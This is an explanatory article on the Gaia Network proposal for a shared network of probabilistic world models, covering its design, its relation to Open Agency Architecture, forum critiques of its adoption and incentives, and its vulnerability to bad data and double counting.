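# Responses to the Gaia Network Proposal on LessWrong and the EA Forum

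## The proposal and where it was discussed

The Gaia Network is a proposal for a worldwide network of computer models, each of which would predict how one part of the world behaves and share what it learns with the rest. People and AI systems would consult the network before acting to see the likely effects of their actions. Roman Leventov and Rafael Kaufmann set out the idea in *Gaia Network: a practical, incremental pathway to Open Agency Architecture* (2023), a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the informal debate about AI risk. Leventov is an independent researcher and a founding member of the Gaia Consortium, a group of organisations and individuals working on the idea. Kaufmann's company, Digital Gaia, was building software for farms and land-restoration projects. A follow-up post appeared in January 2024 on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective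 altruism movement. Few people debated the two posts, and three readers did nearly all of the questioning.

Leventov and Kaufmann explain the design by comparing it with the Web. The network would have causal, probabilistic models in place of web pages. The models are causal, so they can be used to estimate the effects of untried actions, and probabilistic, so each estimate is a spread of possible values instead of a single number. Each model is held by a program called a Gaia agent and has a target, which may be one thing, such as a plot of land or a person, or a class of things, such as all farms. A machine-readable description, called the agent's context, links the model to its target by listing which sensors feed the model, which equipment it can control and how both connect to the model's variables.

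The Gaia protocol would play the role that HTTP plays for the Web, letting agents publish models, query one another and pass on updates. It would require only that every model have a context and a form that allows at least approximate Bayesian inference. In Bayesian inference, a model starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over some unknown quantity, and uses data to revise it into a posterior. Agents would not have to agree. Unlike Wikipedia, which keeps one article per subject, the network could contain two agents with rival models of the same farm, and users would use whichever predicted better.

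### A maize trial, step by step

The fullest account of how the network would work is *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer* (2024), written mainly by Kaufmann. It follows an imaginary plant geneticist who wants to know whether a new strain of maize raises yields. Her data cover two fields of ordinary maize and two of the new strain, with the soil quality, rainfall and yield for each of two seasons. In these invented data, the new strain averages about 36 units of yield and the ordinary maize about 16.

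Her model is hierarchical, which means that specific quantities (this field, this season) depend on more general ones (the strain's average yield anywhere). Written out, it is roughly

$$\text{yield} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\alpha_{\text{strain}} + \beta_{\text{soil}} + \beta_{\text{rain}} \cdot \text{rainfall},\ \sigma\right)$$

Each harvest varies, with spread σ, around a baseline for the strain, adjusted for soil and rain. The new strain's baseline is centred on the ordinary strain's baseline plus an improvement, δ. This improvement is the most general quantity in the model because it describes what a breeding technique does for maize and isn't specific to any one trial.

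Before she can run the model, she needs a prior for each of these parameters. For the effect she is testing, researchers usually choose a nearly flat prior that rules out only absurd values, so that her hopes don't bias the result. For everything else she wants a sharp prior, because earlier research has already estimated those quantities precisely. Collecting that research by hand is slow, and real models can have hundreds or thousands of parameters. Kaufmann argues that scientists therefore often fall back on unjustified assumptions, entered as single numbers with no uncertainty.

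With the network, she adds a short annotation to her code and leaves the rest unchanged. The annotation links a parameter to its definition in a shared dictionary, the Gaia Ontology. In the sample code, the parameter is the percentage improvement in maize yield with CRISPR, a gene-editing technique. The software then finds every published study with a posterior for the same entry and combines the posteriors into a pooled distribution, which her model uses as its prior.

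Pooling here means averaging the numbers that describe the distributions, such as their means and variances. If one study estimates the improvement at about 10 per cent, another at about 20, and both count equally, the pooled distribution has a single peak around 15, whereas overlaying the two curves would keep both peaks. Averaging suits studies that measure the same thing with some noise, but works less well when their results differ because they measured different things. Kaufmann answers that such a parameter probably stands for several categories and needs splitting up. For studies that define their quantities differently, contributors would publish "lens models" that translate between the definitions.

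The sample code imports a quantity, δ, that is nearly the same as the one the geneticist is trying to measure. If earlier trials of gene-edited maize had found gains of 10 per cent, that prior would pull her estimate well below what she would get from her eight harvests alone. Kaufmann acknowledges in a footnote that the import affects the result, and points out that the geneticist can switch off the annotation to see the result from her own data, though she has to remember to do this.

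She now runs the model, which uses priors to set expectations for each field, then updates those priors with the harvests to produce posteriors. To publish, she commits the study to the code-sharing site GitHub. The network stores her posteriors for the annotated parameters and passes them to the other studies that use those parameters, but she keeps her raw data. Each study has an append-only record of its posteriors, so earlier versions remain available. Her result can shift the other studies a lot while the pool is small, but less as it grows. It also feeds into higher-level models, such as one that forecasts how crop technology will affect world food security.

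In return she earns credit, counted in free energy reduction. Kaufmann describes free energy informally, as the discrepancy between what a model has inferred and the information available to it. The standard formula in Bayesian statistics is

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\right) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(y \mid \theta)\right]$$

where *p(θ)* is the prior, *q(θ)* the distribution the model settles on and *y* the data. The first term measures how far the model had to move from its prior, and the second how well the settled values explain the data. If another breeder imports a prior that our geneticist helped to improve, and it already sits near the values his own harvests support, his model has less far to move and *F* comes out lower. That drop is the value of her contribution to him. On the same formula, a confident prior in the wrong place raises *F*, so a misleading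 contribution would count against its source.

Credit is subjective because the receiving study measures it, so the same posterior can be worth a lot to one study and nothing to another. Modelling habits also differ between fields, so a unit of credit in agronomy may not equal a unit in medicine. In a separate comment on the EA Forum, Leventov wrote that trade would settle the "exchange rates" between these private valuations. Neither author had worked out how that market would operate. The weights in the pool are also subjective. Each study may set its own with a trust model, which estimates how reliable a contributor or dataset is, so two studies that request the same pooled distribution can get different answers.

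In the last step, a farm uses the geneticist's result. The manager of Ada's Acres, 30,000 hectares in the American Midwest, faces poorer soil, herbicide-resistant weeds and erratic weather, and is considering regenerative farming. The farm uses a decision engine, a program that queries the network to simulate and compare possible actions. It combines the published trials with results from every other connected farm to estimate, for any mix of seeds, products and practices, the next harvest, the chance of crop failure and the longer-run effects on soil and weeds. Kaufmann expects most of the demand for models to come from decision engines like this one, and expects scientists to learn from that demand where better models would be most valuable.

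All of this is a scenario set "a few years from now". According to a footnote in the primer, nobody had yet deployed the network on a large scale; only Fangorn, a prototype for land-use projects, existed. Kaufmann omits the mathematics and the argument that the network would settle on the truth, and he covers the economics and the modelling of trust only briefly. He discusses only models whose parameters have a readable meaning, and leaves neural networks, whose internal quantities mostly have no such meaning, for a later article.

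### Open Agency Architecture, and where Gaia departs from it

Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a plan by David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as Davidad. It would use AI systems close to general human ability to build a detailed simulation of the world. Developers would then train an AI inside the simulation and formally prove, within it, that the AI respects people's broad preferences and avoids catastrophic outcomes. Leventov and Kaufmann share much of Davidad's outlook. They too think the central problem is getting through the dangerous period of AI development without a disaster, and that giving an AI the whole of human values is a separate, less urgent task. They also want people to state their preferences as conditions of the world, described in a shared model, so that different groups can negotiate over them.

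Leventov and Kaufmann disagree with him about how modelling should connect to action. In OAA's diagram, as they read it, building the world model is step 1 and carrying out plans is step 4, in one enormous loop that serves all of civilisation. The Gaia Network would instead consist of many small loops. A farm's agent, for example, would observe the farm, update its model, recommend a change and then observe the effect. They expect this to catch errors early, because every model is soon tested against reality, and to make it harder for anyone to exploit a flaw in a model or mistake the model for the world. The argument is strongest where results come quickly, as with annual harvests, and much weaker for events that are rare or have never happened.

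According to Leventov and Kaufmann, small loops would also fit existing institutions. They ask who, under OAA, would train and run the policies that carry out the grand plan, what legal standing those policies would have, and whether the scheme implies a planned economy "all the way down". In the Gaia Network, firms and public bodies would still make their own decisions, and some decision engines would act much as regulators do now, for example by requiring banks to change how they model risk. The contrast may be somewhat overdrawn, because a passage by Davidad that they quote in a footnote suggests he had already considered letting the same services both model and act. They maintain that separating the two functions is a mistake even in theory.

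The other departure is that the Gaia Network would start out less formal than OAA. OAA needs precise specifications of its models, of people's preferences and of the constraints on the AI, because a proof needs a precise statement to prove. Davidad also wants the models to use infra-Bayesianism, an extension of Bayesian reasoning for situations in which one cannot put a single probability on every possibility. The software for that did not exist when Leventov and Kaufmann wrote. They proposed starting at once with ordinary approximate Bayesian tools, letting companies and scientists build models separately in each field, and connecting the fields once exchanging information became worth the money. Infra-Bayesian models could replace the simpler ones later, and in the limit the network could become as strict as OAA.

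In the meantime, they give up the guarantee. A network that runs on approximate inference can indicate that a catastrophe looks unlikely, but it cannot prove that an AI will avoid one. Leventov and Kaufmann reply that formal guarantees based on oversimplified models produce false certainty, and that a fairly complete Gaia Network would assess risk better than government agencies, companies and think tanks do now, with little exchange between them. That reply compares a finished network with today's institutions and leaves open whether the network would do what OAA was meant to do.

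Work on the Gaia design began in 2018, for purposes well beyond AI safety, so the word "pathway" in the first post's title needs some care. In *Open Agency Architecture*, LessWrong's reference page on the subject, Lakin, Leventov and niplav call the Gaia Network a variant of an open agency architecture that is related to Davidad's plan but "not directly descending from it".

### Dates, participants and reception

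The first post went up in December 2023, by the 25th, when a comment elsewhere on LessWrong linked to it. Its main critic was a reader whom Kaufmann, posting as Kaufmann Nedal, addresses only as "Steven". Steven found the post confusing and asked for concrete examples of what a Gaia agent would do for somebody. He added that he was not its target audience and was offering advice for future pitches. In reply, Kaufmann described his own company's experience and promised a follow-up on LessWrong.

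*Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer* (2024) seems to be that follow-up. It opens by conceding that the first post had said little about how the network would work. It was posted on LessWrong on 18 January, where one reader asked how the authors would keep bad actors from misusing the tool, and one reply came from the authors' side. The LessWrong copy had lost its footnotes, so a note at the top sends readers to the EA Forum version, posted on 26 January. Several of the qualifications above, including the one about imported priors, appear only in those footnotes.

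Agustín Covarrubias wrote the longest critique, on the EA Forum. He had spent about two hours on both posts and thought the primer was a great improvement on its predecessor, but he remained deeply sceptical that the project could succeed. Leventov answered him at length, and Covarrubias wrote back. The thread also contains a summary that the forum's staff generated automatically, which is not evidence of anyone's opinion.

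| Post | Forum | Date | Points | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First post | LessWrong | December 2023 | 22 | 8 comments, chiefly Steven and the authors |
| Primer | LessWrong | 18 January 2024 | 3 | One question, one reply |
| Primer | EA Forum | 26 January 2024 | 4 | Chiefly Covarrubias and Leventov |

Points on both forums are a tally of votes in which established users count for more. They are a rough measure of attention and approval among regular readers, not a measure of whether an idea is sound. By that measure, the Gaia posts received little attention or approval. In September 2025, the list of posts on Lakin and colleagues' page showed 22 points for the first Gaia post, 80 points and 22 comments for Davidad's original OAA post, and 169 points and 40 comments for a detailed explanation of his plan by two other writers. Most of the neighbouring posts on the list, but not the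 Gaia post, carried the symbol for the Alignment Forum, a more selective sister site for technical research.

Leventov and Kaufmann thank Davidad and Justis Mills for feedback on the draft of the first post. The acknowledgement shows that Davidad read at least some of the draft before publication, but not what he thought of it, so it isn't an endorsement.

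## Why anyone would join: usefulness, incentives and adoption

The "Steven" who questioned the first post was Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. In a comment on *Gaia Network* on LessWrong, he asked for examples, which could be invented, such as five Gaia agents, each with an explanation of what a particular person or institution would gain from it. Leventov pointed to the land-management agent in the post's appendix and listed several more. One would recommend news and papers, another would plan someone's spending around long-term goals, and another would decide when to store or use electricity, given prices, weather and expected demand. Most could also serve a group, such as a team of readers or the users of a small local power grid.

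Byrnes replied that people could already build all of these without having heard of Gaia, and asked what the network would add. Leventov conceded that joining would bring little or no advantage while the network had few models and agents on it. He therefore preferred to begin with the applications. Startups would build them separately, without a common protocol, and would become interested in one only when they had grown large and could see the value of exchanging information across fields. He still wanted work on the protocol to continue in parallel, because advanced AI might arrive soon.

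Leventov gave two reasons for having a shared protocol. One is that it lowers transaction costs, as the internet does for computers and SWIFT does for banks. Without a standard, each pair of applications needs its own connection, so *n* applications may need up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, compared with *n* adapters to a common protocol. Two applications are better off with one direct link, but twenty could need up to 190 links, compared with 20 adapters. This arithmetic supports both Leventov's case for a large network and his concession about a small one. However, it assumes that most pairs of applications have something worth exchanging, which is far from obvious for a pair such as a reading recommender and a factory's energy controller.

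His other reason was safety: the more economic activity runs over a transparent network, the less room a rogue AI has to act unseen. Leventov granted that persuading everybody to join on these grounds would be a tough political challenge, though he thought it would be easier than the economic upheaval that OAA seemed to imply. Safety is a weak reason for a single company to join, because the company would pay the full cost of connecting while everyone would benefit, including the companies that stayed out.

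### A nutrition app and a farm

Byrnes then narrowed his request to one story in which somebody building a specific AI tool runs into a specific transaction cost, and Gaia lowers that cost in a way the authors can explain. He had tried to read everything Leventov linked to and could not make up a single such story himself. He added that it would be even better if a real developer confirmed that the cost was a central problem.

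Both authors answered. Leventov gave the example of a hypothetical startup whose app plans family menus. To keep the app free, the startup wants to sell anonymised user data to hedge funds that trade shares in food companies. It has to negotiate with each fund separately and has no principled way of setting a price. With Gaia, it would publish a technical description of its data, and the network would find buyers and arrange fair payment.

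This is a recognisable transaction cost, but the remedy depends on the market that the authors had not yet worked out. Leventov also said his example sounded just like Numerai Signals, through which a hedge fund already rewards outsiders for stock-market signals. He expected Gaia to reach more kinds of buyer, including food manufacturers and public health agencies. That is a claim about scope, and it again raises Byrnes's question about what people can build without Gaia.

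Kaufmann answered from his company's experience with farmers and leaders of land-restoration projects, who need to prove their environmental impact to donors or buyers of carbon credits. Digital Gaia's *A Web3 native AI brain for the regenerative economy*, a pitch for the company's platform, says that established verifiers charge a lot and use opaque methods, while projects that skip verification have much less access to funding. This shuts small projects out of the market. Kaufmann told Byrnes that existing "climate AI" products don't help because they are closed. A buyer cannot find out why the software assumed that a hectare had captured a certain amount of carbon, or why it recommended rotating soybeans with alfalfa over growing maize alone.

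He expected adoption to go in stages. The first farmers to join would benefit at once, because the models would start from published research and field reports. Their results would make the estimates more precise for those who joined later, and the remaining uncertainty would give scientists a reason to run experiments. Eventually the models would spread to related areas. Some greenhouse operators were already interested, and they would need models of energy use as well as of crops.

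The farm case meets Byrnes's request for a concrete person with a concrete cost. It does less well on what the *network* contributes, because the benefit on the first day comes from an open, well-documented model, and one company could supply that to one farm with no network at all. The network's own contribution begins when farms learn from each other, through what Kaufmann calls federated partial pooling. In a simple version of partial pooling, the estimate for farm *j* is

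$$\hat{\theta}_j = w_j\,\bar{y}_j + (1 - w_j)\,\mu, \qquad w_j = \frac{n_j}{n_j + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

where *ȳ* is the average of the farm's own *n* observations, *μ* is the average across all farms, *σ*² is the noise in a single observation and *τ*² is the real variation between farms. Suppose that *σ*²/*τ*² is 4. A farm with one season of records then takes 80 per cent of its estimate from the other farms, and a farm with 36 seasons takes 10 per cent. Newcomers gain the most, and the farms with the most to teach gain the least. Those farms would need some other reason to take part, such as payment.

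It is also uncertain whether credit buyers would accept a transparent model in place of a recognised certificate. Digital Gaia's *Impact Certificates*, an appeal on a forum for funding crypto projects, argued that the company's assessments would draw their legitimacy from the scientific method and not from any authority. The market has continued to use authorities. For example, a Colombian developer planned in 2024 to list its credits on an established registry and have an outside body assess the results every year, according to Carbon Pulse's *Colombian carbon developer prepares to sell first Indigenous-led biodiversity credits*. A good open model might make that assessment cheaper, but someone buyers trust would still have to sign it.

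### The Fangorn pilot

Kaufmann's main evidence was Fangorn, the prototype that Digital Gaia demonstrated in the first half of 2023. Its chief partner was Savimbo, which manages community-led farming and forest projects in Colombia. In *Gaia Network*, Leventov and Kaufmann describe each Fangorn node as a Gaia agent for one piece of land. The node picked a suitable model and data sources, estimated the model's parameters, predicted how the land would develop and, where the model allowed it, recommended actions. It then shared its results with other nodes.

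The team used ChatGPT with GPT-4 to turn expert knowledge, scientific literature and field reports into model code, written in a language based on NumPyro, a Python tool for probabilistic models. The model combined the projects' own reports with public satellite data to produce a versioned assessment of past and expected performance that investors, donors and credit buyers could check.

Kaufmann told Byrnes that the pilot had validated the first two stages of his theory, the immediate benefit to farmers and the improvement as farms shared results. He said it had worked so well that users kept calling to ask for a finished product. Neither he nor the post gives the number of farms, the accuracy of the predictions or how much the estimates narrowed as nodes joined. The calls suggest that people found the software useful, but they don't show how much of the value came from the model and how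 much from the connections between farms, which is what Byrnes was asking about.

Kaufmann also volunteered that the pilot did not fully implement or validate the free-energy economics or the trust models. He considered neither crucial in a small, controlled trial, though both would matter at scale. That seems right for a trial among partners, but the gap is especially awkward for the farm case. A project that sells credits has a motive to exaggerate, and part of Fangorn's data came from the projects' own reports, so a buyer would care strongly about how the system assesses its sources' reliability. The economics was also meant to reward the farms that have the most data and the least to gain.

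The team did not turn Fangorn into a product because it lacked money. *GaiaHub*, a public code library that Digital Gaia built around Fangorn in 2023, gives an idea of how far the shared models had got. Its stated aim was to describe all the world's agriculture and help a billion farmers, but its one working test environment used data from an indoor hemp farm in Virginia. The company was still looking for experts with field data on outdoor crops and on agroforestry, which is closer to Savimbo's work.

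Savimbo had other options too. It had announced a partnership with a different AI firm in February 2023, according to *Savimbo and KUNGFU.AI Partner to Bring AI to Rainforest Conservation* (2023). In December 2024 it described its Villagarzón pilot as the world's first certified biodiversity credit project, so certification evidently still mattered to it.

Kaufmann had asked Byrnes to say whether the reply helped, but Byrnes did not answer in the thread, so it is unclear whether it did. Digital Gaia's *A planetary AI copilot network to overcome the Metacrisis* tells a fuller story, in which Fatima, who runs a community farm in Mexico, learns through the network that some of her traditional maize draws nitrogen from the air and earns extra income by selling the seeds to other farmers. This is close to the kind of anecdote Byrnes wanted, but her farm is one of 600 million already connected.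 The story gives a reason to join a vast network but doesn't explain why the first hundred farms would have joined.

### Covarrubias's objections on the EA Forum

Agustín Covarrubias raised the same difficulty for society as a whole in a comment on the primer on the EA Forum. He wrote that success would require changing how people plan, fund, carry out and publish science, and persuading businesses and individuals to make their decisions with a complicated new system, all before advanced AI arrives. He called this an unprecedented amount of coordination and said he would be very surprised if the project spread beyond "a few niche stakeholders". He added that few scientists know much about Bayesian methods and fewer still want to use them, and he questioned why they would change the way they work to join a network that offers little at the start.

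Leventov agreed that the chances of overall success, and of uptake by human developers and decision-makers, were low. He called the cold start problem "huge" for any system whose value depends on the number of its users. But he said the first few users are the hardest to persuade, so multiplying the effort of winning them by the number of users the network eventually needs would overestimate the total. This is correct, and it makes the later stages look easier, but it doesn't show how to get through the first one. Leventov relied for that on early adopters who would benefit from model-based decisions before any network existed. Like the farm, they would have a reason to use the models but not yet to connect them.

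He also argued that anyone who doubted Gaia should doubt OAA more. OAA would need AI to automate at least 99 per cent of the technical work of translating current science into infra-Bayesian terms, and by his estimate at least a hundred times as many scientists had heard of Bayesian methods as of infra-Bayesianism. Covarrubias agreed that he was more sceptical of OAA than of Gaia, though he found OAA less specific and so harder to judge. The comparison helps someone choosing between the two plans, but it does not make Gaia more likely to succeed.

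Leventov's most ambitious reply was that something like the Gaia Network would emerge "by default". He argued that once enough AI agents and decision systems use explicit world models to simulate their options, they will gain so much from pooling their best models that scientists and companies will independently build pieces of such a network. Covarrubias answered that this sounded good but rested on many hidden premises. He did not list them, but the prediction does depend on several. Developers would have to choose models with readable parameters even when neural networks without them predict well. Companies would have to gain more from sharing what their models had learned than from keeping it from competitors. The separate pieces would also have to join into one open network rather than a few private ones. If all of this happened by default, it would be less clear why anyone needed to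 fund Gaia in particular.

Covarrubias thought a convincing prototype could answer much of this. He also asked why AI companies would adopt the system, a question that belongs with the safety case.

He was more critical when he compared the proposal to crypto projects. He saw a familiar pattern, in which a technically ambitious plan to remake large parts of society comes with little explanation of how to get there, and he had noticed that Digital Gaia's Twitter account was full of references to blockchains and related ideas. Digital Gaia did have ties to crypto. In its appeal on the crypto forum, it sought $200,000 and proposed "Proof of Impact NFTs", digital tokens backed by its models' assessments. In a separate crowdfunding campaign, it promised to "defeat Moloch", a nickname for destructive competition that leaves everyone worse off, and raised about $144 from 20 people plus $4,059 in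 matching funds.

Leventov replied that cryptography has legitimate uses in the project, especially in letting people prove a contribution without revealing private data. He would not himself claim that the project could slay Moloch, only that it would probably help against such pressures. Covarrubias still distrusted blockchain proposals that don't explain why they need the technology, but he called his own point "kinda weak" and, at best, "discrediting by association". The tokens are relevant to adoption because the company intended to use them to pay people who supply data and models. It matters more whether these payments would attract useful contributions than whether the project resembles other crypto schemes.

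### How far AI tools have lowered the cost

Leventov also conceded to Covarrubias that the Gaia Network is not feasible without massive help from AI tools that can do most of the work. The evidence on this point has moved in his favour since early 2024.

The clearest demonstration is *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026), which gave an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, a 56-line instruction file and a short description of each dataset. The agent wrote a model in Stan, a widely used language for Bayesian statistics, ran it, received a score for how well the model predicted data the agent could not see, and kept or reversed each change. Lower scores are better. On invented data from 20 groups with anonymous labels, the agent's first attempt was a hierarchical model with partial pooling, the structure Kaufmann relies on for farms. It scored 1.500, compared with 1.494 for the process that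 generated the data. On a harder problem with 500 noisy points and some extreme outliers, the agent improved its score from 2.16 to 1.23, against an unreachable ideal of 1.14.

Dürr tried only five datasets and found that the agent sometimes added structure that was not there, because it repeatedly tuned its models against the same hidden test data. In one case, it put bends into a straight-line relationship. If such a model were published on a shared network, everyone who imported it would import the mistake too.

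Other work points to the same strength and weakness. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to compute a posterior that has no exact formula. When it could not run code, it set the problem up correctly but did not carry out the calculation. When it had a Python environment, it wrote a correct program and came very close to the true answer. *RefineStat* (2025), however, found that language models often produced flawed programs when simply asked for them, and got better results by checking each program's statistical diagnostics and regenerating the parts that failed.

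*Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) is especially relevant because its experiments use NumPyro, as Fangorn did. A program can run and pass its software tests while giving wrong probabilities. Statistical checks, such as whether the program recovers known values from simulated data, catch such errors. When language models wrote programs from scratch, repairs guided by these checks worked better than every alternative in the study, including review by another language model.

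AI can also do more of the routine work of science. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes an earlier system in which a language model writes a statistical program, criticises its fit to the data, revises it and chooses the next experiment. *LLM-BI* (2025) proposes helping scientists who don't know Bayesian methods by turning beliefs stated in plain language into a working model, although Dürr notes that the method has so far handled only linear regression.

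These results considerably weaken the objection that too few people can write the models. In 2023 Digital Gaia needed a team of specialists and a long conversation with GPT-4 to write one. A coding agent can now draft and improve a standard hierarchical model largely on its own if somebody sets up sound checks, and newer AI models than the ones in these studies should do better. People or AI systems must still match each parameter to the network's shared ontology and translate between studies that define their quantities differently. Dürr's agent did neither of these tasks, since it worked on one dataset at a time.

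Cheaper modelling also makes Byrnes's question harder to answer. A farm that can cheaply get a good model of its own has less need of a network to supply one. The same tools can write a one-off connection between two applications, so a shared protocol would save less in transaction costs. They cannot generate fresh data from other people's fields, so the case for joining rests increasingly on that data and its holders' willingness to share it.

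That willingness is in doubt, since 69 per cent of US farmers have privacy concerns about sharing their data and the use of AI in farming remains limited, according to *Private Computation Space* (2026). Gaia's design partly addresses these concerns, because a farm would publish its posteriors and keep its raw records private. But posteriors can reveal a lot. In the simplest normal model, anyone who knows a farm's prior and posterior for its average yield can calculate the average of the harvests used in the update. Leventov and Kaufmann recognised in *Gaia Network* that businesses would need private and secure inference before they joined, and left its design to a later paper.

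## Combining models, judging sources and keeping out bad actors

Even if farms and scientists agreed to share their posteriors, anyone consulting the network would need a reason to trust the combined result. In *Gaia Network*, Leventov and Kaufmann argue heuristically that the network would settle on a truthful model of the world and withstand attempts to corrupt it. They found the indirect evidence reassuring and were still looking for direct evidence. Most of the published doubts about this part of the design are their own, in an appendix and footnotes. Commenters focused on usefulness and adoption, and only one, on LessWrong, asked about misuse.

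### The argument that the network converges on truth

Leventov and Kaufmann first argue that the network will move towards the truth as long as agents can filter out or ignore bad contributions. They rely on the physicist E. T. Jaynes's view of Bayesian probability as the logic of science. An agent takes the network's current state as its prior, updates it with new observations and publishes the posterior, which gives the next agent a slightly better starting point. Over time this should correct every error that matters, whether it came from a noisy measurement or a faulty model. Errors that no observation could reveal, such as those about lost historical facts, are in their view irrelevant to the network's purposes.

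They then argue that once the network holds truthful knowledge, filtering out very large amounts of bad material will take few resources. The record is append-only, so a false model adds noise but cannot overwrite anything. Bayesian updating is also reversible, so agents can revisit old parameters and states and give good models more weight and bad ones less. Sources of poor models would find it harder and harder to get attention. They compare this to open-source software and the immune system, and conclude that the network grows more robust as it takes in more errors and more kinds of error.

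The Bayesian step is sound if a model can represent the truth, informative data keep arriving and the agent weighs its sources correctly. The agent's posterior will then normally converge on the right value. Leventov and Kaufmann assume the last of these conditions. Each half of their argument assumes the other half's conclusion, and this feedback could make the network better or worse. A mostly accurate network is easy to clean and attracts honest contributors, but users of a mostly inaccurate one have poor standards for judging anybody. Leventov and Kaufmann think "even moderately useful and trustworthy" would be good enough to start the improvement, but they don't estimate how useful or trustworthy the network would have to be.

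The immune-system comparison has a similar gap, because the network can learn from a false model only after someone discovers it is false. Immune systems also sometimes attack healthy tissue, and the equivalent here would be a network that rejects a correct result because it is surprising.

### How much depends on the trust model

A small example shows what the trust model has to do. The numbers are an invented illustration and come from neither post. Two studies independently estimate how much a new farming practice raises yields. One finds 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 2, and the other finds 14 per cent with a standard deviation of 4. The usual Bayesian method weights each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by the variance:

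$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i w_i/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \hat{\sigma} = \left(\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

Here *m* is a study's estimate, *σ* its standard deviation and *w* the weight, from 0 to 1, that the trust model gives it. With full trust in both studies, the pooled estimate is 10.8 with a standard deviation of 1.79, which is smaller than either study's own.

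Kaufmann does not commit to this rule. A footnote to the primer allows a weighted average "or other combination" of the numbers that describe each posterior. An equal average of the means and variances would give 12 with a standard deviation of 3.16, which is less certain than the first study alone. Kaufmann told Byrnes that estimates would narrow as more farms joined, so he probably has something more like precision weighting in mind.

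Suppose a dishonest source now reports 30 per cent with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled estimate rises to about 25.4, because the false report's stated precision is greater than that of the two honest studies combined. If the trust model cuts the false report's weight to 1 per cent of its original value, the estimate falls to about 11.4. The pooling formula is the same in both cases, so nearly all the protection comes from the trust model.

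Ordinary updating would correct the error eventually, but slowly. Suppose a farm adopts the corrupted pool as its prior and then measures the effect itself, getting 11 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 every season. After one season its estimate is still about 23 per cent, and it needs 71 seasons to get below 12. But the conflict is obvious much sooner, because the first season's result is more than six standard deviations from what the prior predicted. A trust model that checked for such conflicts could downgrade the source within a year. The authors' small loops help most with this kind of early detection.

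Kaufmann sketches several kinds of trust model. The simplest, a "beauty contest", adds up the credit other studies have given a contribution, so a ring of fake studies could inflate the total by crediting one another. "Web of trust" models search the pattern of credits for such rings. More ambitious models use outside evidence, such as the publisher's credentials, an analysis of the code or a third party's check of the data. Kaufmann expects agents to converge on the right model for each kind of parameter as evidence about quality builds up.

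He refers readers to the first post for a defence of that expectation. The trust models there are "just more models on the Gaia Network", so they need judging too. At some point the judging has to rest on something from outside the network, such as a harvest, an audit or a reputation earned elsewhere.

The problem gets worse when identities are easy to create. A hundred sources that each report 30 per cent, and each get 1 per cent of the weight of a fully trusted source, together shift the pooled estimate as much as one fully trusted source would, back to 25.4 per cent. Giving newcomers almost no weight would prevent this, but it would also leave the small, honest projects that Kaufmann wants to help with almost no influence. Coding agents now make it easy to write a sound model, but also a plausible fake. The Fangorn pilot offers little evidence on this problem because it did not fully implement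 the trust models.

Rolling back a bad contribution is easy in this example, because an agent that kept the separate reports can subtract the false one and recover 10.8 exactly. Rollback becomes harder once other studies have used the corrupted pool as a prior and published their own posteriors. Somebody has to trace every affected study, and each research team may have to rerun its model on data that only it holds. A rollback also cannot reverse a planting decision that a farmer has already made.

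### Counting the same evidence twice

Honest contributors can also corrupt the pool. Suppose the second study had followed the primer's advice and used the first study's result as its prior. Its own data still give 14 per cent with a standard deviation of 4, so its posterior is 10.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.79. If the network then pools that posterior with the first study, it counts the first study twice. The result is 10.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.33, which is too close to the first study's estimate and looks more certain than the data justify.

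The remedy is to take the imported prior out of the second study's posterior before pooling. In terms of precision,

$$\frac{1}{1.79^2} - \frac{1}{2^2} \approx \frac{1}{4^2}$$

which recovers what the second study learned from its own data. Pooling that with the first study gives 10.8 and 1.79 again, as it should.

Without this correction, the error can compound. If both studies hold the 10.8 estimate and keep pooling it with each other as though it were fresh evidence, their precision doubles every round. After ten rounds the standard deviation is about 0.06, even though there is no new harvest data. It would then take more than 5,000 further estimates as precise as the second study's to move the pooled estimate halfway to a new value.

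Kaufmann comes close to addressing this problem in the footnotes to the EA Forum version. He writes that the challenge with imported information is to keep track of the grounds for it, and that the network does this "in a sense". Switching off a parameter's annotation would isolate a study's own evidence, but this step is optional, and he describes no procedure for removing shared priors before pooling. The annotation also marks a parameter for publication, so a scientist who switched it off might drop out of the pool for the quantity she had studied. He calls the studies' records "effectively independent", but also explains that adding one study shifts the posteriors of the others.

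Designers of other distributed systems have faced the same problem. In belief propagation, a standard method for inference across a network, each node's message to a neighbour excludes the information it just received from that neighbour. This prevents double counting if the network has no loops. If there are loops, evidence can return to a node by a longer route and be counted again. Scientific studies that borrow from one another would form many loops.

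Engineers who combine sensor readings with an unknown overlap can use a more cautious rule called covariance intersection. For a single quantity, its usual form keeps only the more precise estimate. That would give the right answer in the double-counting example, but it would discard the second study when the two were independent. The Gaia Network could avoid this trade-off by recording which data each posterior is based on. It already has to track contributions to assign credit, so it seems the designers could prevent double counting if they made this tracking part of the pooling rule.

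### The authors' own doubts

The appendix to *Gaia Network* lists several open technical questions, including what Leventov and Kaufmann call the message passing sufficiency hypothesis. In message passing, each agent exchanges updates with the agents it is connected to, and no central program monitors the whole network. The question is whether this is enough for good credit assignment, which means working out which contributions deserve credit for an improvement. Suppose a soil study improves a maize study, which in turn improves a farm's forecast. The farm can measure what it gained from the maize study, but it can't tell from that measurement how much of the gain began with the soil study. Leventov and Kaufmann leave open whether the network needs a more elaborate mechanism that accounts for the wider pattern of interactions. If it does, payments and any trust model based on past credit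 would be less reliable than the basic design suggests.

As part of the same question, the authors ask whether message passing would let agents keep learning better models without developing trapped priors, which are beliefs held so firmly that contrary evidence barely moves them. Double counting can produce trapped priors because it raises confidence without new evidence. The authors don't claim to know whether message passing would prevent this.

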